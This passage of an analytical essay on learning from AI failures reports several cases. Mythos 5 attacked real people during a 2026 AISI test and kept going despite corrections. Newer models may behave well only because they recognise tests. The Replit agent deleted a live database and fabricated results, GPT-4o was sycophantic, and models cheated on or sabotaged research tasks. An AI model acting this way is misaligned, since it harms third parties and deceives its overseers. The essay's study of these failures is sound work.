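Replays can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In one of several incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, an internal research model broke into other organisations' systems during a test, then stopped when it realised that the systems were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record of that run, it usually carried on. A company that looked only at the original run might have concluded that the model could be relied on to stop.

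A replay shows how an agent's situation affects what it does, but not how training made the agent respond that way. To test a cause in training the same way, developers would have to retrain the model with one thing changed, which is far more expensive than a replay.

### The July 2026 test incident

The most thorough public use of replays followed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test that Christiano described in Toronto. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. AISI had been testing AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.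 In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code past a software project's maintainer, but AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

The model was clearly involved, but investigators soon found faults in the test too. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet with their cybersecurity safeguards off. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers hadn't told the agents not to manipulate people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in these tests. That should prevent the same accident in AISI's tests, whatever made the model behave as it did, but many companies use agents that need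 the internet to do their jobs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. The obvious explanation was that it had mistaken real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by editing the summary the model used to keep track of its work. They went back to just before it submitted the harmful code and added up to sixteen clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the situation.

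With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all sixteen clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3 and 31 per cent.

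If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made the attacks less common, so the replays are strong evidence against that explanation. The missing instruction looks like an important part of the cause. However, a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what guides it during a task, and the wording of the question also mattered. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they had said that the attack would harm a real person. When investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

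Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way. The investigators listed fifteen kinds of bad argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Less capable Claude models used these arguments less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning" and thinks the motive was probably to complete the task.

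### The search for a cause in training

AISI suspects that training favoured reasoning that helped the model finish its tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. It calls its evidence indirect, because it had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic does have that information. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, one of which involved Mythos 5. Anthropic had said in July that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In the assessment it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Replays had given much the same result as AISI's. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully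 change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Another model in these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The two models did similar things for different immediate reasons, so a fix that worked for one might have done little for the other.

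Anthropic then searched its training data and its production models back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found examples in records of reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding this reasoning. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training.

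This is close to the subtle trait that the goblin method would probably miss. Biased reasoning has no telltale word, and Anthropic found no single reward that it could remove. The extra training may work well, but it doesn't identify the cause, so it is harder to predict where the problem could return.

### Two explanations for the same improvement

Later Claude models did much better. AISI put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

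Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain the improvement. But the newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, but the two differ mainly in how confident they are. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that training may have helped and say only that they can't confidently credit it.

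Models can also get the same score for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered harmful code in these scenarios, so both scored zero. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly objected that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. Removing those obstacles would probably make GPT-5.5's score worse, but nobody could predict that from the scores alone.

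### When more data cannot separate two causes

Mathematicians call this problem partial monitoring. In each round, a learner chooses an action, suffers a loss that it may not see, and receives some signal. Unlike a learner that has fallen into a trap, it can always continue, but it may never receive the information it needs. Its regret is its total loss minus the loss it would have suffered by taking the best single action in every round.

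Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2014) proved in *Partial Monitoring* that, for every such problem with a finite number of actions and outcomes, the smallest regret a learner can guarantee grows in one of four ways as the number of rounds, T, increases. The last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Type of problem | What the learner can find out | Growth of regret | Regret after a million rounds |
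|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens, so it needs no information | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Actions worth considering anyway reveal which of them is better | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | It sometimes has to take a poor action to learn which good one is better | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | No combination of actions reveals which one is better | T | 1,000,000 |

In the first three cases, the average regret per round is zero or shrinks towards zero. In a hopeless problem, it never does.

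Suppose the hospital's summaries omit allergies because either the scanner loses pages or the model drops lines. Each night the hospital has time to rescan the records or rerun the model, but not both. The right choice adds no loss, and the wrong one adds a loss of 1 because the omissions remain. The hospital's only feedback is whether doctors find the summaries easy to read, and they always do.

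| Action | Loss if the scanner loses pages | Loss if the model drops lines | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescan the records | 0 | 1 | "Easy to read" |
| Rerun the model | 1 | 0 | "Easy to read" |

The hospital receives the same signals whichever cause is at work, so it has no basis for acting differently in the two cases, and even a million more ratings from doctors wouldn't give it one. If it rescans on a share s of T nights, it makes (1 − s)T wrong choices when the scanner is at fault and sT when the model is. One of these is at least T/2, so over a thousand nights the hospital must expect at least 500 wrong choices in one case or the other.

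It would help to have an action that produces a different signal for each cause, such as having a pharmacist compare a night's summaries with the paper records. If the cause never changed, one such audit would identify it. If the cause varied from night to night, the hospital would have to keep auditing to learn which cause was more common. The problem would be hard if each audit cost as much as a wrong choice, but easy if it cost less than half as much.

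The same reasoning applies to the newer Claude models. If they behave well in every test they recognise, running a thousand more recognisable tests will give a more precise measure of how they behave in tests, but won't show whether they are better aligned. Investigators need to vary separately whether the models recognise a test, for instance by removing the clues that reveal it while leaving the opportunity to attack unchanged. If the models then attacked more often, recognition would explain at least part of the improvement.

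Such tests may become harder to build. In 89 per cent of AISI's simulated replays of the incident, the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. AISI couldn't be confident what these replays meant, so it left the model out of its main analysis.

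## Whether a failure that was seen and explained gets acted on

Survivability, detection and attribution are necessary for learning from failures in use, but not sufficient. People can survive a failure, notice it and trace its cause, yet leave the fault in place because the failure didn't seem serious enough to justify a repair. Other developers whose systems have the same fault may never hear about the failure.

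In October 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch, and the foam damaged one of its booster rockets. Atlantis survived, and NASA had seen the strike and knew where the foam came from. But the mission had gone well, so NASA treated it as a success and investigated very little. Early the next year foam came off again and struck Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven of its crew. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* recounts that investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes.

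### Learning from rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, used rocket launches to compare how much organisations learn from success and from failure. They studied more than 4,600 launches, 426 of which failed, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. They used a regression to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while past successes made little difference.

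They also estimated that, a year later, organisations still had 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, about 70 per cent of the knowledge from failures and 4 per cent of the knowledge from successes would remain after three years. Organisations learned little from small failures and near misses. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that Desai advised them to study those instead of waiting for a major failure.

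The launch figures may exaggerate how much organisations learn. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated a thousand events, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, so past failures had no effect on later ones. The kind of regression that Madsen and Desai used still showed a learning effect. In one such dataset, each past failure seemed to lower the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, although the chance was only 1 per cent to begin with.

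Part of the explanation is that a run of successes can end only with a failure, so each failure comes when the current run is at its longest, and a new run of successes usually follows. In the regression, this pattern makes it look as if successes raise the risk of failure and failures lower it. Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the launches, and they note that additional controls can weaken the problem, so some of the learning may be real. They also studied liver transplants, using a better method that estimates how one operation's outcome affects the next few, and found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

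The two studies disagree about whether organisations learn from large failures, but neither gives much reason to expect that they learn from small ones. Bennett and Snyder also cite research by Tucker and Edmondson, who watched nurses at work and concluded that hospitals were not learning from their daily problems. Correcting the chart and telling nobody, as the nurse does in the hospital summariser example, is quite normal behaviour.

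One reason employees keep small failures quiet is that they expect to be blamed. Edmondson asked executives how many of the failures in their organisations deserved blame, and they usually said 2 to 5 per cent. When she asked how many were treated as if they did, they said 70 to 90 per cent.

### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that people fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes, and so feel safer. They tested this with decisions about imaginary space missions. In one experiment, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read about earlier near misses. They argue that reading about near misses lowers the risk people feel without changing the statistical risk, and so encourages them to take bigger chances.

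Engineers might be more careful with a real spacecraft than people are with an imaginary one, where a bad choice has no consequences for them. But Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data that fit the same pattern. People who had escaped flood damage by luck became more willing to let their flood insurance lapse.

A near miss is usually only weak evidence that a hazard is safe. Suppose NASA's managers had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that foam strikes were harmless and a 50 per cent chance that one strike in twenty would destroy a shuttle. After one harmless strike, the probability of the dangerous possibility should have fallen only to about 49 per cent. It would have taken 43 harmless strikes in a row to bring it below 10 per cent.

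How people describe the event also affects what they do next. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The AI escapes of 2026 can be described either way, and they partly reassured Kapoor and Narayanan but alarmed Christiano.

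Unlike NASA, AI developers can replay a near miss many times and count how often it ends badly, as Anthropic did with the model that stopped attacking when it realised its targets were real. If a company finds that the run ends well in only ten of fifty replays, its managers will have trouble calling the original a success.

### Small enough to survive, large enough to matter

If organisations respond only to serious failures, they can learn only from failures that are small enough for people to survive but large enough that managers will spend money on preventing another.

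How large a failure must be before a company acts on it can make a large difference to how much the company learns before going bankrupt. Suppose a company sees and explains every failure, failures that cost ten times as much are ten times as rare, and any failure costing more than £100 million bankrupts it. If the company corrects its systems after every failure above £1 million, one in a hundred of those failures is ruinous, and its chance of learning five lessons before going bankrupt is 95 per cent. If it ignores everything below £20 million, one in five of the failures it acts on is ruinous, and the chance falls to 33 per cent.

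AI companies could lower this limit by deciding beforehand what will make them act. For example, a rule could require them to pause the work after any unauthorised access to an outside computer, regardless of whether anyone was hurt or how alarmed managers felt.

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite a warning before launch. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account from the following week, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company had come to release the update despite the warning.

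Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The standard evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the new version on the basis of the good results, and later called this "the wrong call".

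The users in the A/B test probably liked the model partly because it flattered them. A larger test would therefore have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. The testers were the only people in the process whose job was to judge whether the model was behaving well, and OpenAI had no rule for what to do when their judgment conflicted with the quantitative results.

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

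OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even minor updates. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.

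The narrower lesson seems to have held. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gave the model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). But a company has less reason to remove a fault if its customers ask for it back. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained that they missed the older model, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers.

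There is less evidence that OpenAI has acted on the broader lesson, which is to listen to testers when their judgment conflicts with the scores. A falling sycophancy score shows that OpenAI now measures a fault it used to miss, but the next fault may be one it doesn't measure. The goblins were a mild example, since a reward for a pleasing style again had an effect that nobody had checked for. Better evidence would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because testers disliked a model with excellent scores.

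### How a lesson leaves the company

An AI company can conceal a fault in an internal model much more easily than a rocket maker can conceal an explosion after launch. The rocket maker's competitors can start checking their own rockets the same day, but other AI developers often learn about a fault only if the company publishes an account, as Anthropic did with Claude Code and OpenAI did with its long-running model.

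Companies don't always act promptly on failures they have seen and explained. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months but disclosed the incident only after independent researchers had revealed it. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure. Around the start of October 2026, it announced that it had alerted more than a hundred organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

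Even a public disclosure may come too late to help. According to a letter to OpenAI from the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026), OpenAI published a statement about the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had gone after outside targets. A week is very little time to redesign a test, though it may be enough to pause one.

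### What the law makes companies report

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have tried to make disclosure less voluntary. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. An official code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets deadlines for these general-purpose models.

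| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | The same harms and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
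| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

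The EU's duty for the most capable models has applied since August 2025, and California's law since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU has moved to postpone its high-risk rules, until December 2027 for most systems, so the rules in the first row of the table have little practical effect for now.

The EU rules require a developer to report a harm once there is a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. California's law has no similar wording about suspected causes. It gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and a developer that disputes that its model caused an injury could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident. Reporting on suspicion is better for learning, because developers can take months to trace a cause, and an investigator who hears about the failure early can preserve evidence that might otherwise disappear.

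Most of the triggers require serious harm, so they leave out the near misses that organisations already tend to ignore. The exception in California is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer has to report this only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so California's law might not have required a report. The break-in fits the EU code's trigger for cybersecurity breaches better.

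The reports also go to officials, not to other developers. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027, so there are no official first-year figures yet. Companies may report more openly if their rivals can't read the reports, and a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers. But an anonymised summary probably won't contain what an engineer needs to find the same fault in another model. An AI regulator could privately send technical details to developers whose models might share a fault, much as the nuclear industry's institute passes on what it learns about reactor incidents.

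Employees can report what a company leaves out, but the law gives them limited protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed its protection to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who comes across a danger by chance may therefore have to rely on more general laws. Nolan quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who says that California protects people who report a problem to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations.

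### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

The limits of that protection became important in October 2026, when it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and both had helped write the 2025 paper recommending that developers monitor models' written reasoning. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

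*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first statement accused the researchers of handling sensitive information outside company procedures. In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to a news site and denied doing anything improper with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

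Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ. Korbak said the company's reason, given verbally, concerned how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

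OpenAI replied that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It also praised their work and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI has not said publicly exactly what the three did wrong.

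Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whose account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an auditor. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons for such rules. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, and such details could help someone steal a model.

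The dismissals can still discourage people from sharing findings, whatever the reason for them. Auditors depend on employees to explain logs and suggest where to look, and employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this problem without revealing anything about the three cases by giving staff written rules on what auditors may see and naming someone who can quickly approve exceptions.

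The amount of access matters as much as the rules. OpenAI gave METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which critics thought was too short. For the launch of its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI says outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing its methods for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the model, and recommended changes. If the new contracts give auditors weeks instead of days and a right to publish their conclusions, the researchers' fear that OpenAI would cut back outside access will look less justified.

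### Testing whether reports change designs

A regulator that receives five hundred incident reports a year knows that companies are reporting, but not whether anyone builds AI systems differently as a result. It could partly find out by checking how often new incidents have a cause that an earlier report already described. Suppose 12 of the 40 incidents it investigates in one year are repeats, and 4 of 40 the next year. The fall would suggest that companies are acting on the reports, but it could also mean that they have become less willing to report embarrassing repeats.

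The regulator could avoid relying on companies' own reports by testing each developer's next model for faults that others had reported. It would also need to test for a similar fault that nobody had reported, because models may improve for other reasons. Suppose a fault that the regulator has described to every developer appears in 20 per cent of test runs, and then in 8 per cent with the next generation. Meanwhile, the unreported fault falls from 20 to 17 per cent. Telling developers about the first fault would then probably account for about 9 of the 12 percentage points by which it fell. The tests would have to be hard for the models to recognise, and the two faults would have to be about equally easy to fix.

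Developers could make the results easier to interpret by recording what they changed after each report, and when. If a developer fixed the fault before the report arrived, the report didn't cause the fix. Researchers should also test their method on simulated incidents in which nobody learns anything, as Bennett and Snyder did, to see whether it still shows an improvement.

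## AI failure types sorted by the three conditions

People can learn from some AI failures much more easily than from others. When a chatbot gets a date wrong, its developer can learn from the mistake with little harm done, but if a system seizes control of a country, nobody may be able to act on what the failure taught. The table assesses ten types of failure against the three conditions.

| Failure type | Survivable | Noticed in time | Traceable to a cause |
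|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual error | Meets | Meets | Partly |
| Agent destroys a user's data | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Agent exceeds its permissions | Meets | Partly | Partly |
| Biased decisions visible only in aggregate | Meets | Partly | Partly |
| Dependence or delusion linked to chatbots | Meets | Partly | Partly (disputed) |
| Flawed advice that many people accept | Meets | Fails (disputed) | Partly |
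| Poor work on safety research | Partly (disputed) | Fails | Partly |
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | Fails (disputed) | Partly | Partly |
| Takeover by a misaligned system | Fails | Fails (disputed) | Fails |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Partly (disputed) | Partly (disputed) | Partly |

Nobody has measured these conditions for all ten types, so the marks are judgements about the typical case, except for weapons and takeover, where they are about the worst case. Informed people would mark several types differently, especially where the mark is "disputed". The survivability column is about society as a whole, so a failure can meet that condition and still kill people.

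### Factual errors and deleted data

Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report with references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) classes both mainly as failures of a technical component, the simplest of its four levels of AI failure. Both came to light because someone could compare the AI's output with a reliable record. A reader can look up a reference, and the traveller learned the airline's real policy when it refused a refund.

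Developers can rarely say why a model invented a particular reference, so this type of failure only partly meets the attribution condition. But they can prevent most repeats without knowing the cause, for example by having ordinary software check every reference against a library catalogue.

The clearest example of an agent destroying data is from July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI programming agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

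Lemkin noticed the loss quickly and recovered the data, even though the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the records for good.

The agent wrote that it had panicked, but an engineer can't repair panic, and a model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong. Replit found a more useful cause in the agent's access to the live database during development work. It began automatically separating development from the live database to "prevent this categorically", according to its chief executive, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Replit also improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These changes don't explain why the agent ignored instructions, but the separation should prevent the same loss even if later agents still ignore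 them.

### Bias that no single decision reveals

Suppose the AI screening tool in the earlier hiring example shortlists 20 per cent of ordinary applicants but only 16 per cent of equally qualified ones who took time off to care for a relative. Detecting that difference reliably would require results from about 1,450 applicants in each group. A small employer might need decades to collect that many. The company that sells the tool to thousands of employers could have enough within days, but only if it records who took time off and chooses to compare the two groups.

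A gap in shortlisting rates between applicants with and without a career break may not be caused by the break, because the groups may also differ in experience. Investigators can test this by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the break. If the tool still prefers one of each pair, the cause is the break or the way the application describes it.

With the right data, researchers can trace a failure to a specific cause. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Among patients with the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker than the white ones. The algorithm based its scores on predicted cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen for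 extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Obermeyer's team could show this because they had scores, costs and health records for nearly fifty thousand patients, while a doctor who saw only a few of those patients could not have noticed the disparity.

People also disagree about which differences between groups are unfair, and more data won't settle that.

### Dependence and delusion

Chatbots are now part of some mental health crises, but it is hard to know how many they cause or worsen. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this meant about 560,000 people in the first group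 and 1.2 million in each of the others, though some people belong to more than one.

These figures count people in distress who use ChatGPT, whether or not it harmed them. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) looked for a chatbot's influence in the records of 215,712 patients at a medical centre in Nashville. It found 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of these cases, and seemed to set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

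OpenAI counted users with symptoms from any cause, while Bergson and colleagues counted patients whose clinicians had written down that a chatbot was involved. The two figures therefore measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues think theirs fits OpenAI's. A clinician who never asked about chatbots would have recorded nothing, so the 28 cases are probably an undercount. Twenty-four of them date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the theory that the model's flattery was partly responsible, but by then more people were also using chatbots and more clinicians had heard of the problem.

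Causes are often mixed even within a single case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose psychosis was caused mainly by a drug, but the chatbot also appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerability interacts with a chatbot's tendency to agree and to make things up. If this is right, there may be no simple answer to whether the illness or the chatbot caused an episode, because neither would have been enough alone.

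The person harmed may not survive. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who died by suicide in 2025. Society can learn from such a death, but it can learn sooner and with less harm from people who recover.

Developers can improve their products before the question of cause is settled. OpenAI worked with clinicians to change how GPT-5 responds to people in distress, and the clinicians judged that it gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis and similar conditions. This is useful evidence about the answers, but it doesn't establish that fewer people became ill. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Danger signs are also easy to miss because, as OpenAI notes, they can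 be subtle and spread over many messages. Bergson and colleagues want studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs, which would give much better evidence about causes.

### Advice that people are glad to receive

Bad advice about a marriage is harder to detect than a wrong date because the user has nothing to check it against. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values.

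Severe examples were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 such conversations a day. Milder problems were much more common in some areas, reaching about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some people repeatedly asked for messages to send to a romantic partner and seemed to send them word for word. A few later came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

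Users gave more approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to the average conversation, so relying on user ratings to find these conversations would be misleading. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048 per cent of conversations. They think the true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

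The detection mark is disputable, since Sharma and colleagues did detect the pattern. But they found only what was visible in conversations, and most consequences of advice happen outside them. People also often discover that advice was bad by comparing themselves with someone who acted differently, and if nearly everyone asks the same model, there may be nobody to compare with.

But approval isn't always a sign of a hidden fault. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that many people may want to defer to someone else on some decisions. A person who is bad at writing difficult letters may be right to let an AI write them.

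### Safety research that looks sound

AI companies increasingly use AI agents to study whether the next generation of AI is safe, and an agent might sabotage this work. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests for sabotage in which a model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company. Some of its tasks concern safety and others concern ordinary research, such as making a model better at mathematics. A model that does worse only on the safety tasks may be holding back on purpose. Another AI model grades the work, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like for each task. This grading should catch the kinds of sabotage that the testers thought of, but it may miss others.

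A more ordinary danger is that an agent does bad research without meaning to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much safety research depends on judgements that people make badly, such as how far a result in a small experiment applies to a much more capable model. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes their reviewers don't catch. They may also make mistakes that no reviewer expects. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

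Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a new model has an even chance of being dangerous, and that five different tests each pass 20 per cent of dangerous models and all safe ones. If the tests fail independently, a dangerous model passes all five with probability

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

and the chance that a model which passes them all is dangerous is about 1 in 3,000. But if the same agent designed all five tests and gave them the same blind spot, any dangerous model that passes one will pass the rest. The chance that the model is dangerous is then 1 in 6. Every individual result is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time won't find the problem.

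Some bad work is easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45 per cent of the time. In 29 per cent of samples from a similar test, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. The testers could tell because they knew the tasks were impossible. They don't know the answer in advance when they ask an agent whether an unreleased model is safe.

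In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't rely on this, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A company that wrongly clears a customer-service model can withdraw it, but a mistake about a model capable of takeover might be impossible to recover from. People who doubt that any AI could take over would therefore say that mistaken safety assessments meet the survivability condition.

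### Weapons and takeover

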